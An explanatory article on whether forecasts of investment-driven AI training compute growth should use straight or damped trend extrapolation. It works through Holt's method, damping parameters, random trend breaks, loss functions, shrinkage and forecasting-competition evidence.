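# Damped or straight: how to extrapolate AI growth that is driven by investment

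## What it means to damp a trend, and why AI growth raises the question

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity from its own recent growth. The simplest form, a straight trend, continues the latest growth rate unchanged throughout the forecast. A damped trend starts at the same rate but lets it fade, so each year adds less growth than the year before. Damping dates from the 1980s and is now routine in statistical forecasting. Forecasters disagree about whether it suits AI, where companies have kept growth going by deliberately spending more each year.

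Choosing a straight or a damped forecast makes a large difference for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced of their day) has grown about 5 times a year since 2020. A straight forecast for five years from now is therefore 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or about 3,000 times today's figure. A damped forecast is lower, by an amount that depends on how quickly the growth fades. If compute grew 4 times in the first year and then 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2 times (numbers invented for illustration), it would reach 210 times today's figure.

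That gap is wider than the uncertainty about the growth rate itself. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4 to 6 times a year, and over five years a straight trend at those rates leads to roughly 1,000 and 7,800 times today's compute. The invented damped path ends far below both. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Five years of growth from there gives about 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations on the straight trend and about 10²⁹ on the damped path.

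Experience with other data is the reason to take the lower number seriously. Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos report in *7.2 Trend methods*, a section of their forecasting textbook, that straight trends tend to come out too high, especially further ahead, and that damped methods are arguably the most popular choice for forecasting many series automatically.

### Levels, growth rates and log scales

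A forecaster uses a time series, a set of measurements of one quantity in date order, to estimate the quantity's current size, called the level, and how fast it is changing, called the trend or growth rate. In the textbook's example of Australian air traffic, the estimated level for 2016 is 72.5 million passengers and the estimated trend is 2.1 million more each year. The straight forecast for five years ahead is therefore 72.5 plus five times 2.1, or 83 million.

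A growth rate can fall while the level keeps rising. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A damped forecast of a rising series likewise predicts slower growth but no decline.

Air traffic in the example grows by the same number of passengers each year, but training compute grows by multiplication, which is hard to show on an ordinary chart. Epoch AI lists a University of Montreal vision network from May 2010 that took 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations to train. If a chart showed this network as one millimetre high, Grok 4 would be about 1.4 million kilometres high, more than three times the distance to the Moon. A logarithmic (log) scale gives equal heights to equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Each factor of ten is called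 an order of magnitude.

Constant percentage growth makes a straight line on a log scale, because multiplying a number by 5 always adds the same amount, about 0.7, to its base-10 logarithm. After t years of fivefold growth:

log₁₀(level) = log₁₀(starting level) + 0.7 × t

Epoch AI gives the trend in three equivalent forms: growth of 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Over five years, that adds up to 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about a 3,000-fold increase.

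Whether a trend is straight depends on the scale. A forecaster who applied the airline method to the raw compute figures would add the same amount each year as was added last year, which is four-fifths of today's level, and would forecast only 5 times today's compute after five years. Few people who follow AI would call that a continuation of the trend. For series that multiply, a straight trend therefore means a straight line on the log scale, and damping means bending that line so that compute still multiplies every year, but by a smaller factor each time.

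### What the AI series measure

Training compute is an input: it measures what developers put into a model. To track what they get out, researchers use several other series.

The evaluation group METR measures the task horizon, which it calls the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which a model should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert would take, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR warns that its current set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

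For a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale that gives more weight to success at harder tests. A straight ECI trend adds the same number of points each year, so the index needs no log scale. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared.

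Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, one that has been through only the first stage of training, predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes it as a measure that rival developers could share. It does not capture anything that happens after that first stage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

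### Testing a forecast on data it has not seen

Someone who tries enough curves will find one that fits any past series well, so a good fit is weak evidence about the future. The usual remedy, which Hyndman and Athanasopoulos describe in *3.4 Evaluating forecast accuracy*, is to estimate a method's parameters on one part of the data and check its forecasts against the part held out. For example, one could fit straight and damped trends to training compute up to the end of 2022 and see which came closer to the models of 2023 to 2026.

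AI capability series are short, which makes such tests hard to run and tempting to skip. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits METR's task horizons with an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. The fit is in-sample, meaning that the curve was fitted and judged on the same data, because there were so few points, according to a footnote. METR prefers constant percentage growth for the same kind of data. It objects that the early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. New measurements might settle a disagreement like this one, but fit alone will not.

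### The dispute over AI growth

One reason to bend AI forecasts downward is that fast growth usually fades, and forecasters seldom know when. A forecast that allows for no slowing is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Gardner and McKenzie introduced the damped trend in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985), complaining that most methods assumed any trend would continue unabated.

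There are also reasons specific to AI. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that the growth of compute would probably slow soon. Because the next steps up would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the returns were uncertain, investors would build in increments, selling the product and looking at the revenue before deciding how much more to build. Bigger projects also take longer to get from decision to finished product, which lengthens the wait between increments. This argument doesn't depend on a physical limit or a crash. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures still show growth of 5 times a year, and it says there that the trends appear set to continue through 2030. That is some evidence against an early slowdown, though a six-year average would change only slowly if one had begun.

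The argument against damping is that AI growth depends on people choosing to fund it. Epoch AI attributes most of the increase in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, and a smaller part to better hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is quadrupling every year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. On this view, the growth will continue until the people funding it stop, and a forecaster learns more from their finances and plans than from how unrelated series behaved on average.

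In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that more spending keeps producing predictable gains in capability, and that the economic value of steady gains rises faster than exponentially. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026) describes a cycle in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and customers' payments buy more compute.

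OpenAI needs investors to keep believing these statements, so they are better evidence of its intentions than of its prospects. The argument depends mostly on the premise about value. If extra capability earned less than it cost, developers could keep up the pace only with outside money, and outside investors can change their minds quickly. Growth that depends on decisions to invest can end when those decisions change, perhaps more abruptly than a smoothly fading curve would suggest.

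The two positions differ on whether the past behavior of ordinary series, most of which no one was deliberately trying to increase, is a fair guide to a series whose growth a handful of companies decide. Neither position requires fivefold growth to last forever or to stop next year.

### Three meanings of momentum

Objections to damping often appeal to momentum, which here means any mechanism by which growth this year makes continued or faster growth next year more likely. People use momentum to argue that growth will persist, that it will accelerate, or that some of it is already committed. These are different claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

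Persistence means that the growth rate stays the same, so compute that grew 5 times last year will grow about 5 times next year, as a straight trend predicts. OpenAI's cycle of compute and revenue is an argument for persistence, although the company's phrase "The cycle compounds" may sound like a stronger claim. Suppose each dollar of compute brings in enough revenue to buy a fixed multiple of that compute a year later. Compute then grows by the same percentage every year, and the line on the log scale stays straight. The line would bend upward only if the multiple rose as the business grew. If the multiple shrank, for example because the easiest customers had already signed up, the trend would be damped.

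Acceleration means that the growth rate rises. The best-known mechanism is AI that speeds up AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages: a higher ECI supplies more research labour, the added labour increases total research effort, and the added effort raises the ECI again. It is unclear whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate even with compute held fixed. Davidson thinks the first stage has turned out much stronger than expected and that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace, but that a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold research back later.

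Progress on some capability measures has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures and none on a fourth, a coding index on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. But capability can accelerate while training compute grows at its old rate or a lower one, so a forecaster can't assume from these results that compute growth has sped up too.

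Committed growth is capacity that companies have already ordered or begun to build. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so work on many of the large sites due to open in 2028 must already be under way. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known site today. If such projects finish on time, they are a good reason not to damp the first year or two of a forecast heavily. They matter little for the fourth and fifth years, when the capacity in use will depend on decisions that companies have yet to make.

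A company can also commit to a higher level without committing to the current growth rate. An increase from 1.5 million to 3.7 million chips in about 14 months is growth of roughly 2.2 times a year, well below 5 times. The comparison is loose, because the largest data centre is not the same as the largest training run, and developers can also enlarge a run by training for longer. Even so, Hyperion could open on schedule, as the biggest AI data centre ever built, in a year when the growth of training compute was already slowing.

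## How damping works and the two reasons for using it

The damping parameter φ (phi) is the fraction of a trend that carries over from one period to the next. This one number can describe a trend that persists, slows or accelerates. At φ = 1 the forecast is a straight trend, at φ = 0 it has no trend, and in between the growth fades.

Forecasters have two reasons for choosing a damping parameter below 1. First, the trend might break at a date nobody can predict, so a lower forecast limits the expected error. Second, the latest growth rate may be partly due to luck, and so the wrong starting point. For a series as long and steady as training compute, the possibility of a break matters far more than luck.

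### Holt's method and its damped version

The usual way to estimate a level and a trend comes from Charles Holt, who developed it in the 1950s with support from the US Office of Naval Research. Holt's 1957 memorandum went unpublished until 2004, according to Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, a review of this family of methods. The method revises two running estimates whenever a new measurement arrives:

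level = α × (new measurement) + (1 − α) × (previous level + previous trend)

trend = β × (level − previous level) + (1 − β) × (previous trend)

The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1, and higher values make the estimates react faster to new data. The forecast for h periods ahead is then a straight line:

forecast = level + h × trend

Suppose last year's level was 10²⁶ operations, or 26.0 on a base-10 log scale, and the trend was 0.70 a year, which is fivefold growth. The method forecasts 26.70 for this year, but the new measurement is 26.50. With α = 0.5, the new level is halfway between them, at 26.60. The level has risen by 0.60, so with β = 0.3 the new trend is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.67. The low measurement has reduced estimated annual growth only slightly, from 5 times to 4.7 times.

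Gardner and McKenzie multiplied the previous trend by φ in both updating equations and changed the forecast to:

forecast = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × trend

With φ = 0.8, the first year adds 80% of the trend, the second 64% and the third 51%. However many years the forecaster adds, the sum in brackets never passes φ/(1 − φ), so the forecast levels off:

ceiling = level + φ/(1 − φ) × trend

On a log scale, adding one trend means multiplying by one year's growth. For growth of 5 times a year and φ = 0.8, the ceiling is four trends above today's level, or 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times today's compute. Small changes in φ have large effects:

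| φ per year | Forecast for five years ahead | Eventual ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 times today's level | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 76 times | 625 times |
| 0.9 | 377 times | about 2 million times |
| 0.98 | about 1,950 times | about 2 × 10³⁴ times |
| 1 (straight trend) | 3,125 times | none |

When φ is close to 1, the ceiling is too high to be realistic, since no one expects training runs to grow by 34 orders of magnitude. The forecast for the next few years can still be reasonable.

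According to *7.2 Trend methods*, forecasters usually keep φ between 0.8 and 0.98, so a φ of 0.8 damps the trend strongly. But φ applies per period, which may be a month, a quarter or a year. Keeping 80% of a trend each quarter leaves only 41% of it after a year. A forecaster therefore can't take a value of φ from monthly sales data and apply it to annual growth in compute.

Damping lowers the estimated trend before the forecast begins, because φ is also in the updating equations. This matters more for fast-growing series than for ordinary ones. In the example with the disappointing year, φ = 0.8 would bring the new trend down to 0.55 instead of 0.67. The calculations below leave this effect out and start from growth of 5 times a year.

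Methods also differ in when the damping starts. Gardner's review points out that Hyndman and colleagues leave the first period's growth at full strength and start damping in the second. Gardner sees no statistical reason for this. The delay hardly matters for a series growing by a few percent a year, but for fivefold annual growth with φ = 0.8, it raises the five-year forecast from 76 to 224 times the starting level. With AI compute, growth that is already committed could be a practical reason to start damping later.

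Forecasters can also damp percentage growth without taking logs. A method that Taylor published in 2003 multiplies the level by a growth factor raised to the power φ + φ² + … + φ^h, which gives the same curve as damping on the log scale. Gardner called it the most important practical advance in the field since 1985. But OTexts' *7.4 A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods*, from the same textbook as the chapter on trends, leaves out all methods based on percentage growth because they tend to forecast poorly. So the standard advice about φ comes mostly from series that, unlike training compute, forecasters extend by adding a fixed amount.

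### Hedging against a trend that may break

In 1985, Gardner and McKenzie damped trends because straight-trend forecasts kept overshooting, but they had no account of what kind of series would make damping the best possible forecast. *Damped trend exponential smoothing* (McKenzie and Gardner, 2010) supplied one by describing a series whose trend can break at any time.

In their random-coefficient model, chance decides in each period whether the trend survives. With probability φ it carries on, apart from small adjustments. With probability 1 − φ it breaks, and the series starts again with a new slope unrelated to the old one. The equation for the trend is:

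trend = A × (previous trend) + noise

where A is 1 with probability φ and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who knew when the break was coming would draw a straight line up to that date and stop. Without that knowledge, the best the forecaster can do is average over the possible dates. The chance that today's trend is still running h years from now is φ multiplied by itself h times, or φ^h. If it has broken, the new slope is as likely to point down as up, so on average it adds nothing. Expected growth in year h is therefore φ^h × trend, and adding up the years gives the damped forecast. McKenzie and Gardner show that this forecast has the smallest expected squared error when a series behaves in this way.

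φ now has a concrete meaning: it measures how persistent trends are. The average run before a break is φ/(1 − φ) periods, which is 4 periods for φ = 0.8 and 9 for φ = 0.9. For φ = 0.5 it is a single period, and Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, considers it foolish to extrapolate any trend that fragile. The same ratio appears in the formula for the ceiling, because the ceiling is simply today's level plus the growth from one average run.

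In this model, the trend in any single future continues at close to full strength until it stops. The smooth curve comes only from averaging over many possible stopping dates. McKenzie and Gardner write that this reversed their earlier view that the straight trend was roughly true and damping was a precaution for the distant future, where straight lines must eventually fail. They now think real series behave more like a trend that can break, and that a straight line approximates such a trend well over short periods.

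Someone who expects the AI investment boom to stop suddenly, but doesn't know when, therefore has a good reason to use a damped forecast, even though growth will never follow that curve.

McKenzie and Gardner warn that if trends do break at random, the uncertainty around a damped forecast is much greater than the standard formulas imply. There is some evidence that the model describes real data. Sbrana and Silvestrini (2022), in *Random coefficient state-space model*, estimated it directly, and it beat every other single method they tried on the yearly series from M3, a large forecasting competition.

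### One set of beliefs, four forecasts

Suppose training compute is growing 5 times a year, the trend has an 80% chance of surviving each year, and a broken trend means no growth at all from then on. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, treat this pattern, a constant trend that drops to zero at a random time, as a special case of their method and report that many M3 series look like it. After five years there are six possible outcomes:

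| Years of growth before the trend breaks | Probability | Compute after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | same as today |
| 1 | 16% | 5 times |
| 2 | 13% | 25 times |
| 3 | 10% | 125 times |
| 4 | 8% | 625 times |
| 5 (no break) | 33% | 3,125 times |

The straight trend, 3,125 times, is the most likely single outcome, with a one-in-three chance. The median is 125 times, with a 51% chance of at least that much and a 59% chance of no more than that.

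The damped forecast of 76 times is the average on the log scale. The expected number of growth years is 2.69, and 5 to the power 2.69 is 76. The forecast is a hedge that falls between the possible outcomes in the table and matches none of them, so the error is never as large as it could be.

The ordinary average, which weights each outcome by its probability, is much higher, at about 1,090 times. The last row contributes 1,024 of that, so the average depends almost entirely on the chance that the trend never breaks.

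All four numbers come from the same beliefs, and which one to use depends on what a mistake costs. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that asking for "a forecast" without specifying the penalty for errors is not a meaningful request. The standard results apply directly to the example:

- If the penalty is the squared error on the log scale, the best forecast is 76 times. Being ten times too high then counts the same as being ten times too low, and being off by a factor of 100 is four times as bad. This suits someone who cares about orders of magnitude.
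- If the penalty is the absolute error, the best forecast is the median, 125 times. It makes no difference whether one measures the error in logs or in operations, because the middle outcome is the same on both scales.
- If the penalty is the squared error in raw operations, the best forecast is 1,090 times. The raw average is also the right figure for anyone who needs expected totals, such as the expected electricity use of the training runs.
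- If errors in one direction cost more, the best forecast is a percentile. When a forecast that is too low costs three times as much as one that is too high, it is the 75th percentile, which here is 3,125 times. With the costs the other way round, it is the 25th percentile, or 5 times.

A safety regulator who fears being caught unprepared and a bank lending money for a data centre could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still plan for very different amounts of compute. In this example, the straight trend becomes the best forecast once guessing too low is slightly more than twice as bad as guessing too high. Some arguments over whether to damp are probably about how bad each error is.

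The penalty also affects how to read past tests of damping. Many, including Gardner and McKenzie's in 1985, score forecasts by absolute percentage error, which divides the error by the actual outcome. On this measure, a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by any amount. For the six outcomes above, a forecast of no growth has the smallest expected percentage error.

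Gneiting simulates a volatile asset price to show how large this bias can be. A statistician who knows exactly how the price is generated forecasts its true average each day, while a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days the statistician has the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has slightly lower absolute error and about one-eighteenth of the statistician's percentage error. The bias should be much smaller for ordinary business series, whose plausible future values differ by tens of percent, not by factors of a thousand. Even so, some of damping's advantage in such tests may come from how the forecasts are scored.

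### Regression to the mean

The second reason for a lower forecast is regression to the mean, which would apply even if trends never broke. A measured growth rate is the true rate plus noise. The noise in a compute series might come from one unusually large training run near the end, or from a poor estimate for a model whose developer published no details. Noise can raise or lower the measured rate, but people tend to notice and forecast the series that have grown fastest, and noise is more likely to have raised the rates of those series. Their later growth therefore tends to be closer to average.

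The remedy is to pull the measured rate towards the average of the group from which the series came. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

best estimate = group average + w × (measured growth − group average)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true growth rates within the group, and s is the standard error of the measured rate, which is the typical size of the error due to noise. If true rates vary widely and the measurement is precise, w is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the measured rate. As the measurement gets noisier, w falls toward 0 and the estimate moves toward the group average, which becomes the better guide.

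Longer series need much less shrinkage. If a forecaster fits a line through n yearly measurements, each scattered around it by about σ, then:

s² = 12σ² / (n × (n² − 1))

The error variance is so roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the series' length. As an invented example, suppose that single measurements are typically off by a factor of two (0.3 on the log10 scale), and that comparable technologies grow by a factor of 1.5 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in their true rates on the same scale. A measured growth factor of 5 a year then shrinks to 2.6 with three yearly measurements, 4.6 with seven and 4.9 with thirteen.

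The seven-year case resembles the real compute series, which Epoch AI measures from 2020. The standard error in the seven-year case is 0.057, close to the 0.054 implied by Epoch AI's 90% range of 4 to 6 times a year. With seven years of data, the choice of comparison group matters little. If the group grew 3 times a year instead of 1.5, the estimate would be 4.8 instead of 4.6. Growth of 4.6 times a year still leads to about 2,000 times today's compute after five years, compared with 3,125 on the unshrunk trend and 76 on the damped one. Regression to the mean therefore justifies lowering the compute forecast slightly, but not by nearly as much as damping at φ = 0.8 does.

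This calculation assumes that the true growth rate stayed the same throughout. If it drifted, a seven-year average could be a poor estimate of the current rate even if it measured past growth precisely, and more years of data would not fix that.

Shrinkage lowers the growth rate once, while damping keeps lowering it throughout the forecast. The Theta method, which did better than the damped trend in the M3 competition, is a form of shrinkage. Gardner cites a proof that it amounts to forecasting with half the slope of a line fitted to the data. On the log scale, half of fivefold growth is 2.2 times a year, which gives 56 times today's compute after five years, fairly close to the damped trend's 76. After ten years the halved trend reaches 3,125 times and the damped trend only 313. The two curves cross at about six years, which was also the longest horizon for yearly forecasts in M3. A competition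 with that horizon can show that a straight trend is too high, but not whether growth fades or was overestimated at the start.

The two corrections can be combined. Someone who first shrank the compute trend to 4.6 times a year and then damped it at φ = 0.8 would forecast 60 times today's level after five years. But noise alone is a reason only to shrink the trend. Lewandowski's FORSYS, one of the systems that inspired Gardner and McKenzie, damped every trend, and damped noisier series more strongly. That makes sense if noisy trends also break more often. Gardner and McKenzie found FORSYS too conservative, because its long-range forecasts fell well below the actual values of series with a strong trend.

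### What the forecast should fade towards

The standard damping method gradually reduces growth to zero. Applied to training compute, it implies that the largest run eventually stops getting larger. This is a strong assumption, because better hardware would let developers train somewhat larger models each year even if their budgets stopped rising.

The growth rate can fade to some other long-run rate instead. Scott (2017), in *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package*, describes a model of this kind, the semilocal linear trend:

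next trend = D + ρ × (trend − D) + noise

D is the long-run rate, and ρ does the same job as φ, except that it applies only to the part of the trend above or below D. The forecast becomes:

forecast = level + h × D + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × (trend − D)

Suppose the long-run rate is 2.5 times a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the recent growth of AI chip sales, measured in computing power. With growth of 5 times a year today and φ = 0.8, compute grows 4.4 times in the first year and 3.1 times in the fifth. The five-year forecast is about 630 times today's level, compared with 76 when growth fades to zero. Raising φ from 0.8 to 0.9 while keeping zero as the long-run rate would give only 377. The long-run rate therefore deserves at least as much attention as φ. Forecasters who leave it at the software's default make a large assumption without noticing.

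The choice between averages also matters less when the long-run growth rate is higher. If compute still grows 2.5 times a year after the trend breaks, instead of not growing at all, the worst outcome after five years is 98 times today's compute. The median is 781 times today's compute and the ordinary average is about 1,330 times, and both of these are within about a factor of two of the damped forecast. With zero growth after a break, the ordinary average was 14 times the damped forecast.

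Scott illustrates the effect on uncertainty with the S&P 500 share index. The semilocal model and an ordinary model, whose trend can wander without limit, produced similar central forecasts for the next 360 days. But the ordinary model gave the index a small chance of ending near zero, because its trend could go almost anywhere in that time. The semilocal model's range was close to the variation in the previous five years. A long-run rate can therefore be useful even when it hardly changes the central forecast.

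Gardner is sceptical of fading towards a long-term trend and knew of no evidence for it in 2015. Long-term trends end too, and the end looks at first like a brief departure from the trend. When a product's growth phase ends, a forecaster who keeps pulling the estimate back up to the old average will forecast too high. The same could happen with compute if growth of 2.5 times a year is part of the boom. Fading towards a long-run rate needs its own justification, preferably a process that would continue after the current surge in spending. Fading towards zero also needs a justification, although forecasters seldom give one.

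### Momentum in the same notation

A damped trend keeps some momentum whenever φ is above zero, although people often present momentum and damping as opposites. At φ = 0.8, four-fifths of this year's trend carries over into next year. People who appeal to momentum in AI investment are claiming something more specific. They may mean persistence, acceleration or committed growth, and each changes the formula differently.

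Persistence means that φ is close to 1. Setting φ = 0.98 on an annual scale assumes that a trend lasts 49 years on average. That is a long time for an investment boom, though a forecaster looking only five years ahead might reasonably say that the later years don't matter.

Growth accelerates when φ is above 1. At φ = 1.1, growth of 5 times a year becomes 5.9 times next year and 13 times in the fifth year, and compute after five years is about 49,000 times today's. In 1985 Gardner and McKenzie called values above 1 probably dangerous in automatic forecasting. Gardner later quoted Schnaars, who had reviewed 30 years of forecasts about new technologies and markets and warned that accelerating trends had led to the largest errors.

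A milder form of acceleration carries over only part of the latest speed-up:

next trend = trend + κ × (trend − previous trend)

If compute grew 4 times last year and 5 times this year, and κ is 0.5, compute will grow 5.6 times next year and its growth will eventually settle at 6.25 times a year. This would fit a boom in which one good year persuades some more investors to join, but growth doesn't keep getting faster indefinitely.

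When some growth is already committed, φ should vary with how far ahead the forecaster is looking. If orders already placed were enough to sustain fivefold annual growth for two years, the forecaster could set φ to 1 for those years and to 0.8 afterwards. The forecast would then be about 580 times the starting level after five years, compared with 76 times if fading starts at once.

In principle, we can distinguish these cases using past growth rates. If the record is mostly noise, a year that looks too fast tends to be followed by one that looks too slow, because overestimating the level at the end of one year raises that year's growth figure and lowers the next. If growth fades, fast years tend to follow fast years, but the correlation between two years' growth rates is multiplied by φ for each additional year between them. If growth accelerates, each rate exceeds the last by more than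 noise can explain.

Breaks and gradual fading are harder to tell apart, since McKenzie and Gardner show that both lead to the same forecast. The errors differ, though, because a series with breaks produces many small ones and a few very large ones.

These tests have little power on a short series. After one year, the damped path (φ = 0.8) is a factor of 1.4 below the straight trend, and the accelerating path (φ = 1.1) is a factor of 1.2 above it. Both gaps are smaller than the twofold scatter assumed above for a single measurement. After three years the gaps have grown to factors of 5.4 and 2.8, and the data begin to distinguish these paths from the straight trend.

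Forecasters usually let software choose the φ that would have given the smallest errors on past data. Gardner and McKenzie did this for all 3,003 M3 series, and the software selected some damping in 70% or 84% of them, depending on how they set the starting values. The method works less well for a series that has never broken, because the software will pick a φ near 1 whether the trend is safe or has just been lucky so far. A trend with a 0.8 chance of surviving each year would still grow unbroken for six years 26% of the time, and one with a 0.98 chance would do so 89% of the time. Six good years therefore favor the more persistent trend by a little over three to one, which isn't enough to convince someone who had strong reasons to expect a break. Estimating how often such trends end requires data from other series, including those that did break.

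## Forecasting competitions: what damping gained, and on what data

Most of the evidence for damping comes from forecasting competitions. The organisers gather hundreds or thousands of series, hold back the last few values of each, and score methods on how closely they forecast those values. The best known are the M-competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has run for more than 40 years. In the three that tested damping most fully, forecasts with damped trends had average errors roughly 5 to 11% smaller than those with straight trends. But most of the series grew by only a few percent a year, so this is weaker evidence about something that grows fivefold.

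### The first test of damping

Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, reported on the first M-competition, which used 1,001 series from companies, industries and whole countries. They chose the series by quota rather than at random, to cover a wide range of cases. Forecasts ran 6 years ahead for the 181 yearly series, 8 quarters for the 203 quarterly series and 18 months for the 617 monthly series.

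Three years later, Gardner and McKenzie ran their new damped method on the same series, against Holt's straight trend. They scored both by absolute percentage error:

| Periods ahead | Straight trend, mean error | Damped trend, mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| 12 | 19.9% | 16.7% |
| 18 | 24.8% | 21.7% |
| All | 18.1% | 16.2% |

Damping lowered the mean error by about a tenth. The median error fell much less, from 8.8% to 8.4%, and at six periods ahead it was slightly higher with damping (9.3% against 9.1% without). So damping helped mainly by preventing a few very bad forecasts.

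The figures for 12 and 18 periods come entirely from monthly series, because the yearly forecasts stopped at six periods and the quarterly ones at eight. The largest gains were therefore for forecasts 12 to 18 months ahead, a short horizon for planning data centres.

Damping made almost no difference on yearly data. Gardner and McKenzie broke down the results by type for a sample of 111 series, of which 20 were yearly, most with a strong trend. The fitting software damped only about four of the yearly series, and average accuracy was about the same as with a straight trend. The software damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, and forecasts for those series improved.

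The organisers' rankings of 21 methods fit this pattern. Holt's straight trend placed about one rank higher than a no-trend method on the yearly series, where trends were worth extrapolating. It placed slightly lower on the monthly series, where extrapolating the trend often didn't help. Both differences were statistically significant.

The choice of starting values for Holt's method affected accuracy more than damping did. The organisers calculated theirs by working backwards through each series, which often gave negative starting forecasts, and their version of the method had a mean error of 22.9%. Gardner and McKenzie took starting values from a fitted line instead, which reduced the error by 4.8 percentage points to 18.1%. Damping reduced it by another 1.9 points.

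Methods could also damp too much. Lewandowski's FORSYS, which damped every trend, generally had the lowest median error in the competition, but enormous errors on a few series gave it a poor mean error. Gardner and McKenzie's method estimated from the data how much to damp each series, so it could leave a strong trend undamped.

Damping has also worked outside competitions. Gardner tried it in the US Navy's inventory system, where forecasts of demand for spare parts determine how much stock to hold. Straight trends consistently overestimated demand and implied stock levels that Gardner called "ridiculous". The damped trend reduced the investment in stock by 7%, or $30 million, compared with the no-trend method then in use. With the same spending, the Navy could instead have cut the average delay in filling orders from 32 days to 26.

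### M3 and M4

*The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) repeated the exercise on 3,003 series. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) used 100,000 series, 23,000 of them yearly, and also tested machine-learning methods. Both kept the first competition's forecast horizons of 6 years, 8 quarters and 18 months.

The main error measure this time was the symmetric percentage error, or sMAPE, which divides the error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. This largely answers the worry that damping wins because percentage errors reward low forecasts. Under sMAPE, a forecast of twice the outcome and a forecast of half the outcome both score 67%. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, point out that sMAPE even favours high forecasts when the misses are equal in size. If the outcome is 100, a forecast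 of 150 scores 40% and a forecast of 50 scores 67%. A method that overshoots should therefore have had a slight advantage, but straight trends still did worse:

| Average sMAPE | No trend | Straight trend | Damped trend | Theta method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3, yearly series | 17.8% | 19.3% | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| M3, all series | 14.3% | 14.6% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| M4, yearly series | 16.4% | 16.4% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
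| M4, all series | 13.1% | 13.8% | 12.7% | 12.3% |

On M3's yearly series, the damped trend's error was 11% smaller than the straight trend's, and on M4's it was 7% smaller. The advantage grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. One year ahead in M3, the errors were 8.3% for the straight trend and 8.0% for the damped one. Six years ahead, they were 27.3% and 24.0%.

Both methods look weaker when compared with a forecast of no further growth. On M3's yearly series, the no-growth forecast was more accurate than extending the latest trend, and damping improved on the no-growth forecast by only 4%. In M4, the no-growth and straight forecasts tied, even though most of the yearly series kept moving. *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* (2026) reports that the held-back values went outside the historical range in about 76% of them. But the series didn't reliably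 move at the speed that Holt's method had estimated.

M4's second measure, MASE, divides each error by the average size of past changes in the same series. The yearly scores were 3.98 for no trend, 3.55 for the straight trend and 3.38 for both the damped trend and Theta. The straight trend cut the error by 11% compared with no trend, and damping cut it by a further 5%. MASE gives more weight to series whose changes have been getting larger, because their past changes are small compared with the latest ones. That probably explains why straight trends looked better on MASE than on the first measure. This weakly suggests that straight trends do relatively well on series with strong growth.

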